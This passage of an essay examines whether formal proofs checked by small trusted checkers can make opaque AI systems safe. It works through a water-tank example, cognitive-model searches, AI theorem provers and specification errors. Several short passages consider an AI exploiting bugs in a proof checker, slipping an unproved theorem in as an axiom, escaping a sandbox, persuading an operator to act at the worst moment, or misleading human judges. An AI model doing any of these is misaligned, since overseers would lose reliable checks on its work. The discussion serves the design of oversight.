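This is probably the best evidence so far that machines can write formal models of complicated real systems. But checking a model against logs only tests the parts that describe code that ran. In one SysMoBench test, no recorded run used a particular way of taking a lock, so that part of the model went unchecked.

### Predicting what people and animals choose

The most direct comparison between readable programs and neural networks comes from psychology, where researchers have fitted both to the same behavioral data. In a typical experiment, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between a few options whose rewards change over time, and the model predicts the next choice. To do this, the model must infer what the subject remembers, which nobody can observe.

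At first, readable programs were less accurate than neural networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to evolve programs that predict rats' choices. The programs beat psychologists' best hand-written model, but a simple neural network beat both by a significant margin. The programs in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) then beat the best hand-written models for three species.

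A larger search mostly closed the gap with neural networks. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, evolved programs in runs of up to 100,000 steps on five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. They scored each program by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the subjects' actual choices, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. They used data from half of the subjects to guide the search and data from the other half to test the results.

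The best-fitting programs did about as well as neural networks overall, with an average difference of 0.05 percentage points. They did significantly better on three datasets and worse on one, the human dataset, where they trailed by 0.9 points. Even there, they beat the hand-written model by 5.8 points.

Unfortunately, hardly anyone could follow these programs. Kasenberg and colleagues estimated how hard each one was to understand using Halstead effort, a measure based on the number and variety of a program's variables and operations. The best-fitting programs were long and repetitive, and they scored almost 13 times as high as the hand-written models.

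A second search then looked for simpler programs. Each run selected the simplest one it found that kept at least a fixed share of the best program's advantage over the hand-written model.

| Share of the advantage kept | Effort compared with the best-fitting program | How readable the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
| At least 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
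| At least 50% | 10% | Easy to understand |

For these datasets, the table shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by making a program easy to read. In the human experiment, keeping half of a 5.8-point advantage means losing as much as 2.9 points, which could leave an easily readable program nearly four points behind the neural network. For fruit flies, the same rule means losing only about a quarter of a point, and the program would roughly match the network.

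The comparison with hand-written models is more encouraging for the Safeguarded AI proposal. The simplest evolved programs took about 59% as much effort to understand as the hand-written models, and 54 of all 58 evolved programs fitted significantly better. Search can apparently produce readable models that are better than those experts had produced over years of work.

Because the models were readable, researchers could also work out what they implied and check it against the data. One model of human choices replaces its memory of an option's value with the latest reward, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. This implies that a good reward on the last turn makes a person more likely to repeat a choice, while good rewards before that make them more likely to switch. The researchers found this pattern in the data. They warn, however, that a program which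 predicts behaviour well may still work differently from the brain.

Some models fall between a program and a large neural network. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with one to four units often outperformed classical models of learning. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* describes a model that takes its overall structure from psychological theory and uses neural networks for the functions the theory leaves unspecified.

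### Many models that fit equally well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues have long argued that people assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability without checking. Often, especially when the data are meaningful measurements such as medical records, many quite different models predict about equally well. The larger that set of models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. For important decisions, they therefore recommend searching for that simple model instead of training an opaque one and trying to explain it afterwards.

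Kasenberg and colleagues' results partly support this. Their search found programs that kept 90% of the advantage with less than a third of the effort, which suggests that much of the original complexity was unnecessary. But the original programs were so complicated that the simplified ones were often still too hard to understand. On the human data, even the most complicated programs did not quite match the network.

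Many models can fit the same data equally well, which is also a problem for a safety model. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied people's mistakes on puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A language model edited a correct program until the program gave the same wrong answer as a person. After the researchers removed wrong answers that looked like slips, this worked for 49% of the rest, usually by changing only about three lines. The typical answer had two different programs that reproduced it. The language model had already seen the answers these programs explain, so the 49% doesn't measure how well the programs predict people.

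In 1.7% of the reproduced mistakes, the program fitted every example on the screen but gave a different answer to the test puzzle. In these cases, the person may not have made an error, because the examples allowed more than one rule. The tank's log without a jam was ambiguous in the same way.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) suggests adding constraints to the search when different programs behave identically, and *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds some of the checks that human modellers usually make. Researchers can do better by running an experiment for which the programs predict different results. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that argue for rival theories of decision-making, design experiments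 to separate them and run the experiments on people. The agents found that people become less sensitive to differences in a cue as its value grows, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this. For an AI system that could do serious damage, though, the most informative experiments may be too dangerous to run.

### Leaving people's behaviour open

Choosing between four keys is a very small part of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people in general could be both readable and accurate, partly because it would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. The experiments above don't remove that doubt, because even with only four options and plenty of data, the most readable programs could fall several points behind a neural network.

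Their remedy, leaving people's choices open, keeps the model readable, but the more it leaves open, the weaker the guarantee becomes.

The tank shows how quickly the guarantee weakens. Suppose it supplies a village, and the 1/3 chance of a rise already reflects normal use. Now suppose that someone can close the supply pipe for a minute, which makes the level certain to rise in that minute. The model doesn't predict when this will happen and only limits how often it can. In the worst case, each closure has the same effect as starting the tank one level higher. With *k* closures, the highest possible overflow probability is therefore

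(2³⁺ᵏ − 1)/1023, for *k* from 0 to 7.

| Closures allowed | Worst-case overflow probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 100% |

Closing the pipe once is enough to break the 1% limit, and if people can close it as often as they like, the guarantee is useless. The engineers could restore the guarantee for one closure by starting the tank at level 2 instead of 3, but they would have a third less water in reserve. They could also install an overflow pipe that carries away the extra water whatever people do. If behaviour is left open, keeping the guarantee often requires a less useful system or extra hardware.

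The guarantee above holds even if an AI system persuades an operator to close the pipe at the worst possible time, as long as the number of closures stays within the limit. This is a considerable advantage over a model fitted to past behaviour, which would probably miss that case. But if the engineers took the limit from past records, the AI's influence could make the limit wrong too.

Better models of behaviour could justify tighter safety limits, but the psychology programs don't yet provide such models. They are scored on how well they predict ordinary choices, while a safety limit depends on rare ones. A program could have the best average score and still be badly wrong about how often someone closes the pipe three times in an hour.

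Leaving behaviour open works worst when the specification is about people. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If the model lets people respond to a message in any way, it includes someone who reads "drink more water" and drinks a dangerous amount, so the verifier would have to reject even that advice. For the verifier to approve anything, the model must include an assumption about how people respond, and that assumption has to be right for the people who use the chatbot.

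Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using different levels of rigour for different parts of a system, with very strong models of things like sensors and weaker ones of social behaviour. A claim that a chatbot's advice won't hurt anyone would then depend on one of the weaker models.

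## Searching for proofs that a small checker can confirm

Engineers with a model of a system still need a proof that the modeled system meets its specification. They can work out the tank's overflow probability by hand, but for a whole waterworks, or a program with a million instructions, the proof may be too long for any person to write or follow.

The Safeguarded AI plan uses AI systems whose workings nobody can read to search for proofs. Each system must produce a certificate, which is evidence that is hard to find but easy for a simple program, the trusted checker, to check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because nonsense does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. An AI that guesses or tries to deceive can waste computing time, but a correct checker will still reject its invalid proofs.

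Engineers can't rely on an opaque AI to check proofs in the same way, because they couldn't tell whether its verdict of "valid" or "invalid" came from following the proof or only from how plausible the proof looked. They would need another checker for its verdicts.

### A certificate for the tank

A certificate for the tank can be a function *V* that gives each water level a number. *V* must never be negative, it must be at least 1 when the tank overflows, and from any level its average value a minute later must be no higher than its value now.

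The function *V*(*x*) = 2^(*x*−10) meets all three. It is always positive, and *V*(10) = 1. From any level between 1 and 9, the average a minute later is

(1/3) × 2^(*x*−9) + (2/3) × 2^(*x*−11) = (2/3 + 1/3) × 2^(*x*−10) = *V*(*x*),

so it doesn't rise. At levels 0 and 10 nothing changes any more.

The tank starts at level 3, where *V* is 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. After any number of minutes, the average of *V* over all possible runs is therefore at most 1/128. *V* is at least 1 on every run that has overflowed by then, and it is never negative, so the probability of an overflow is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. The exact probability, 7/1023, is a little lower because *V* is 1/1024 instead of 0 when the tank is empty, so runs with an empty tank also add to the average.

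The checker for this kind of certificate fits in a few lines:

```python
from fractions import Fraction as F

def accepts(V, limit):
    return (all(V[x] >= 0 for x in range(11))
        and V[10] >= 1
        and all(F(1,3)*V[x+1] + F(2,3)*V[x-1] <= V[x]
                for x in range(1, 10))
        and V[3] <= limit)
```

It doesn't matter where `V` came from, because a certificate that meets the three conditions may give a weak bound but not a false one. Suppose an AI proposes 3^(*x*−10), which would give a bound of 0.05%. The checker rejects it because its average rises by two ninths every minute. If the AI proposes *x*/10 instead, the three conditions hold, but the bound is 30%, so the checker rejects it if the limit is 1%.

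The same certificate also covers the vaguer model, in which the chance of a rise can be anything up to 1/3. If the chance in some minute is *p*, the average of *V* after that minute is (1/2 + 3*p*/2) × *V*(*x*), which is no more than *V*(*x*) when *p* is at most 1/3. If *p* were 0.4, the average would be 10% higher than *V*(*x*), and the proof would fail.

### Neural networks as certificates

Few systems have a formula as neat as 2^(*x*−10). For systems with several continuous variables, researchers often let a neural network play the part of *V* and train it with a penalty for breaking the conditions. A simple version is

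penalty = *V*(start) + Σ max(0, *V̄*(*x*) − *V*(*x*) + *m*) + Σ max(0, 1 − *V*(*y*)),

where *V̄*(*x*) is the average of *V* one step after state *x*, the first sum runs over sampled states, the second runs over sampled overflow states *y*, and *m* is a small margin. The term *V*(start) pushes the bound down, while the sums push *V* to obey the conditions. A final layer that can't output negative numbers takes care of the condition that *V* is never negative.

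A low penalty on the samples isn't a proof, because it doesn't cover the states between them. A verifier can cover those states by using a grid. Let *d*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) − *V̄*(*x*), which must never be negative. If *d* changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance *r* of some grid point, it is enough for *d* to be at least *K* × *r* at every grid point. With *K* = 2 and *r* = 0.005, for example, that threshold is 0.01. When a point fails, the verifier adds it to the training samples and the network trains again. This process may never succeed, in which case the engineers have no certificate.

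The margin makes the bound slightly worse. For the tank, 2^(*x*−10) has no slack at the middle levels. The function 1.95^(*x*−10) falls by about 0.8% a minute on average, which leaves room for small errors, but its bound is 0.93% instead of 0.78%.

The main difficulty is that the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 points, and one with six has a trillion, which would take more than 11 days to check at a million points a second. With twelve variables, the check would take about 30 billion years. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues tested this kind of certificate on systems with only two variables and random disturbances. Verifiers that divide the space into boxes and split only the difficult ones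 scale better. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues trained and verified a stability certificate for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six variables but no randomness. A power grid has far more variables, so the rules for combining the certificates of connected systems will matter a great deal.

Results have been more encouraging for digital hardware. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues trained networks on random runs of standard chip designs, then used a logic solver to prove that the networks were valid certificates. The method outperformed the best academic and commercial tools on those designs, with computation replacing much of the human ingenuity behind hand-made search algorithms.

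The program that verifies a network is also much more complicated than the few lines above, and more likely to be wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) found inputs that violated properties verifiers had declared proved. This was possible because computers round their arithmetic. The tank's checker avoids this problem by using exact fractions.

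### Training a prover against a checker

Many safety claims don't reduce to a function like *V* and need a proof in a general language such as Lean. A Lean proof consists of steps called tactics, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. Proving a claim this way is rather like playing a board game, since the rules are exact and it's clear when you have won.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for finding proofs in Lean. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left, a tree search tries the suggestions, and Lean carries out each one. Lean also checks the finished proofs, so no person has to grade them. The network then trains on each proof the search completes and gets better at suggesting tactics for the next problem.

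Such a system needs a huge supply of problems. A language model supplied them by translating about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but the system could still practise proving or refuting them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated a great many variants and trained on them before returning to the originals.

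AlphaProof improved steadily with more computation, but it needed very large increases. On a collection of past olympiad problems, it proved about 33% with two minutes on one AI chip per problem and about 44% with 12 hours. With 500 chip-days per problem, including training on variants, it reached about 58%. The first increase took 360 times as much computation and the second took another 1,000 times, so each doubling added between 1 and 1.5 percentage points on average, with no plateau in that range.

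Later provers also proved more problems when given more attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, proved 82.4% of a standard set of competition problems with 32 attempts at each and 88.9% with 8,192. A few months later, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 84.6% with 32 attempts, using a network about one eightieth the size. Better training had replaced a lot of raw computation, which is consistent with the bitter lesson as long as the improvement is general.

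By 2026, the largest formal proofs came from general-purpose AI models instead of specialised provers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a community effort to do the same. Andrew Wiles's original proof, which people already accepted, is 129 pages long.

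### Proofs about real software

Software is closer to what the Safeguarded AI programme needs, and the scale of machine-written proofs has changed abruptly there too. A fuzz test looks for bugs by running a program on many semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. However long it runs, it can only show that the inputs tested were safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem, a formal methods specialist, turned existing fuzz tests into statements about every input.

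EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs for 239 starting points in 123 open-source libraries. From each starting point, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer expected to hold). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have covered them. The work took a few weeks, and Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the results.

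*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each starting point. Nobody will read them, and nobody has to, because a small checker can confirm them.

The proofs leave out a good deal, however:

- They cover only the starting points that the tests use, so a library may have bugs elsewhere.
- A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer.
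- The model assumes that one thread runs at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under a simplified version of Linux.
- Claude found and patched bugs along the way, and a proof about a patched program doesn't cover copies of the old one.
- For some targets Claude didn't find a proof, and Anthropic published the specifications for others to try.

Most people run these libraries on other processors, chiefly x86, and with a different standard C library, glibc. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that the routine for testing whether two pieces of text are equal has 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to reason about. The team, from two security companies, started in mid-September 2026 and within about six weeks had a Lean proof covering a small x86 program's run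 from launch to exit. The proof assumes the exact processor of the team's test machine, and it does not rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins.

Leip also separates the parts of this work by how the effort each one takes grows. Proofs get longer as programs get larger, but machines write and check them. People have to trust the checker and the processor model, and can reuse both for every program. Each program also needs its own statement of what to prove, which is usually much shorter than the proof. If this holds for other systems, machines can do most of the added work that larger programs require.

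### How far to trust the checker

All of this depends on the checker being correct. In July 2026, the core of Lean's main checker, called the kernel, wrongly accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which remains unresolved, says that if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers *n* with 3*n* + 1, every starting number eventually reaches 1. Ramana Kumar had published the supposed disproof, which he produced with help from AI.

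*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one argument in a certain kind of nested definition. Three days after Kumar published, another researcher reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of that researcher's report.

Users can guard against such errors by running a second, independently written checker. However, a week-old version of Nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted the false Collatz proof, because of a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares running a second checker to towing a spare car that won't start when the first one breaks down. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion,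 because the false proof needed two unrelated bugs at once and Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Paulson is right about the record, but it is harder to build a false proof that gets past two checkers than one that gets past a single checker.

The incident also casts some doubt on Kleppmann's claim that it is virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. More computation makes AI better at finding proofs, but also at finding bugs in the checker. An AI under pressure to deliver a proof might find it easier to exploit a bug than to find a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked, though he did see a short spike in bugs that people found in checkers after strong AI models became available.

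Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a proof of its own. He first tried one that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic while it ran, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He then closely supervised Claude while it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved that the rules it enforces cannot lead to a contradiction. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

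The proof about con-leche assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could have affected the result. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now be accepted only if it triggered matching errors in two quite different sets of tools.

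The remaining problem is size, because fewer people can run even a small checker independently when the proof is very large. De Moura says that the current way of running external checkers won't scale to the largest projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that the blogger's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

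### General models against specialised tools

Researchers in formal methods have spent decades building tools for particular kinds of problems, so the field is a good place to test Sutton's claim. Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on it.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for plans that solve every task of a given type. In one of their examples, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. A plan that solves all such tasks is to pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. There are infinitely many possible paths and numbers of nuts, so tests can't show that the plan always works.

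The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, write each plan as a Lean program. The model then had to prove that, for every valid task, each action in the plan is possible when it is reached and the last one achieves the goal. Lean's kernel confirmed the proofs for 12 of 13 types of task. People still supplied the rules, the definition of a valid task and some facts that stay true throughout. If the definition allowed tasks with more nuts than spanners, for example, some valid tasks would be unsolvable and no proof could exist.

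Earlier automatic methods had managed this only in simple cases, such as deliveries with a single vehicle. For more varied tasks, language models had written Python plans that passed every test, but researchers had to show by hand that the plans always worked. Here the general model did much better than the specialised methods.

In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) found nearly the reverse. Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that fits a specification. The study's most detailed results are for specifications written in temporal logic. For the tank, one might be "whenever the level reaches 8, the drain opens within a minute, and it never stays open below level 2". The researchers compared a specialised tool, ltlsynt, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen on 433 solvable problems, with a limit of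 ten minutes for each.

| Method | Output format | Problems solved | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | AIGER | 396 | 5 seconds |
| GPT-5 | SMV | 229 | 107 seconds |
| GPT-5 | AIGER | 150 | 124 seconds |
| Qwen | SMV | 50 | 165 seconds |
| Qwen | AIGER | 4 | 80 seconds |

AIGER describes a program as a circuit of simple logic gates, while SMV is a more readable language. The verifier ran out of time on 42 of ltlsynt's solutions, but the tool's method guarantees that they are correct. In all four areas of the study, the specialised tools beat Qwen and either beat or roughly matched GPT-5, usually on much cheaper hardware.

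This result is weak evidence against general methods, because the test gave GPT-5 very little room to search. It had one attempt at each problem, a limit on how many words it could use to reason, and no chance to correct mistakes. Of its 204 failures in SMV, 72 came from reaching the word limit, 51 from syntax errors and 41 from the verifier running out of time. The verifier found that the program broke the specification in only 40 cases. An AI agent that could read the error messages would presumably fix many of the syntax errors, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

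Sutton's claim is also about what happens as computation grows, which a single comparison can't settle. For this kind of logic, the time an exact method needs can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification, so faster computers only slowly increase the length ltlsynt can handle. The study would test Sutton's claim better if it gave every method ten times and then a hundred times as much computation. Hand-designed algorithms still win on some well-defined problems.

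Which method performs best hardly matters for safety, because the verifier checks every proposed program in the same way. Engineers can therefore run several methods and keep any program that passes. Together, the methods in the study solved 401 problems, five more than ltlsynt alone.

### Prose or Lean

Olympiad results suggest a more serious objection to requiring formal proofs. In 2024, a system built around Lean reached silver with help from human translators. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold, with 35 points out of 42, by writing ordinary prose within the contest's time limit. A follower of Sutton might see Lean as one more piece of human structure that helped for a while and then got in the way. Language models are trained on far more mathematical prose than Lean code, and in prose they can sketch an idea, skip routine steps and use concepts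 that nobody has yet defined in a formal library.

Within weeks, the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had also solved five of that year's six problems, with formal proofs in Lean. This shows that adding a formal step need not reduce performance much, but not that the step is worth adding.

The better reply is that the formal step is needed for trust, not for discovery. An AI can think in prose, pictures or a private shorthand, as long as it ends with a proof the checker accepts. Judges can read six olympiad solutions carefully but not 180 million lines, and an AI that has learned to write convincing arguments could easily mislead them.

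People sometimes cannot fully check even an honest proof written by another person. In 1998, Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees said only that they were 99% certain of the proof. Hales then led a formal proof, which was completed in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives this as one example of a theorem that computers have checked down to the basic rules of logic.

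The results of 2026 support parts of both arguments. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased general model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, so the computer had checked something else, such as an intermediate result. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

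The company warned in its own notes that some results without a formal proof "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). It soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. By themselves, these withdrawals are weak evidence for the value of formal proof. If errors had nothing to do with Lean, the chance that all three faulty papers would come from the 55% of papers without Lean code would still be about one in six, or higher if one shared error led to all three withdrawals.

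The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since 1859. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had written with Claude in about six weeks. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean and that six checkers have accepted it. Alpöge guided the early work, but he says that Claude got far ahead of him towards the end and that he has little mastery of the theory behind the decisive steps.

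Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, says that neither he nor anyone else understands the proof, but he is "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof I have ever encountered". A prose argument of that length from the same AI would have persuaded nobody. The Safeguarded AI proposal is meant for situations like this, in which an AI finds something that no person can follow and people still have good reason to rely on it.

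The case also weakens the claim that formal languages hold back discovery, since this proof exists only in Lean. But mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly, and Alpöge and Claude worked in a library that had most of the basic definitions. An engineer who wants a proof about a new kind of water system may have neither an exact statement nor such a library, and would have to build a formal model while a rival could use that time to design a better controller.

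How much the delay matters depends on when the proof is needed. If an AI had to prove each command safe before sending it, even a five-minute search would be too slow for a tank whose level changes every minute. The engineers can avoid this by proving a fixed controller safe before they switch it on. The certificate 2^(*x*−10) took some thought to find, but it covers every minute the tank runs, provided the chance of a rise stays at or below 1/3.

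## What people must still read and judge

No checker can confirm that the chance of a rise in the real tank stays at or below 1/3. Suppose the tank has no lid and the engineers took their readings in a dry month. On a rainy day, the chance of a rise goes up to 1/2 and the overflow probability goes up to 30%. The certificate still passes the checker because it covers only a model without rain.

The specification can be wrong too. Suppose the engineers want a total overflow risk of at most 1%, but the AI writes a limit of 1% per minute. The checker will then accept a proof about a tank that could have a 45% chance of overflowing within an hour.

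Now that machines write millions of lines of proof, mistakes like these are probably the most likely way for a guarantee to fail. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an article from the formal-methods company Galois, argues that AI has made proofs abundant and that the field must now make trust abundant too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the premise of a recent ARIA funding call, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of proofs, but it is true of models and specifications only if people can tell a good one from a bad one.

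### What a checker's approval covers

Xena advises readers of AI-written Lean code to first check whether the formal statement matches the claim in words. The post's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows Lean would spot this, but the statement itself looks fine, and the problem comes from a definition elsewhere.

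Other statements are far longer. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most exotic of those definitions.

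According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because if the AI had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group that exists, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof is evidence only against mistakes that make a theorem false. Leaving rain out of the tank model makes the safety theorem easier to prove, so a proof is no evidence that the engineers included rain.

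People need to check more than the theorem's statement. The checks in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* include whether the build process compiles the file with the main theorem, since Lean doesn't check a file it never compiles. They also include whether the proof uses any axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) beyond the standard ones. Otherwise, an AI that couldn't prove a theorem could add it as an axiom.

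Machines can do these two checks. According to the documentation for Comparator, a tool for Lean, a successful run means that the proof is of exactly the statement in a separate "challenge" file, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and has passed the kernel. The guarantee has conditions, including that the solution doesn't break out of its sandbox. A person then has to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

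In mathematics, the list of permitted axioms hardly ever changes, so nobody needs to review it for each new theorem. A claim about a real tank always needs further assumptions, such as the 1/3. The engineers can write them as axioms or as part of the model, and Comparator can check that the proof uses no others, but it cannot check whether they are true.

Even a mathematician who accepts a result because Lean verified it is taking something on trust. Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. Most people who live near the tank will likewise never read its model and will rely on somebody who did.

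### Precise specifications that are wrong

In *Intent Formalization*, a research agenda from Microsoft, Lahiri (2026) argues that the hardest part of making AI-written software reliable is now checking whether a specification matches what its user meant. Code can be tested against a specification, but "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

Ordinary requests are ambiguous in ways people tend not to notice. If somebody asks a language model for code that removes duplicates from a list, the correct output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or, if every repeated number must be removed, 1, 3, 4. The model will produce clean code for one of these. A formal specification states the choice explicitly, but the user still has to notice if it is wrong.

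Experts also miss flaws in specifications. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. An automatic test found the gap. In the full evaluation, such tests also found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two with copy-and-paste inconsistencies that people had missed.

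The test works by altering correct answers. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. A computer makes wrong versions of it and counts how many the specification rejects:

completeness = (altered answers that the specification rejects) / (all altered answers).

Suppose the altered answers are an empty list; 2 alone; 2, 2, 3; and 2, 3, 5. GPT-4's specification rejects only the last two, so it scores 50%. Adding the missing requirement raises its score to 100%. A specification must also accept the correct answers; otherwise, one that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Lahiri notes that the alterations have to resemble mistakes that people or AI systems really make, which is hard to arrange.

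People can easily leave the same gap in a safety specification. For example, a controller that never opens the drain would satisfy the rule "The drain never opens below level 2", even though the rule sounds sensible for the tank.

The measured quality of AI-written specifications varies a great deal with the task and the AI. On a large collection of real bugs in Java projects, conditions that language models wrote for the programs' outputs caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. GPT-4's conditions were much better than GPT-3.5's, and on SysMoBench the best language model of 2026 scored about twice the average on the required properties. Both results suggest that stronger models will write better specifications. The OpenAI papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem are a milder case. One contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra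 question open since 1960, but the code's main theorem is only a corollary from the paper. This isn't an error, because OpenAI never said the code covered the conjecture itself.

Many systems have no written requirements to compare a specification with, a point Mike Dodds makes in the Galois essay *Specifications Don't Exist*. In one success that Lahiri describes, a team of AI agents turned published internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 message formats, which a verified compiler then turned into code. That project had an unusual advantage because the standards already specified what each message should contain, whereas nobody has published a standard for what the village expects of its tank.

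### What "auditable" can mean

A model is auditable if a competent person can inspect its assumptions, trace where they came from and dispute them. A small model has all three properties, but a large one may lack some of them.

| Property | The tank's rules | A model of 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Readable line by line | Each line says one thing about the water | Possible in a clear language, though a line may depend on a distant definition |
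| Short enough to read whole | A few minutes | About three months of full-time work at 200 lines an hour |
| Traceable to evidence | The 1/3 comes from a log of readings | Software can keep the links, but people can check only a sample |
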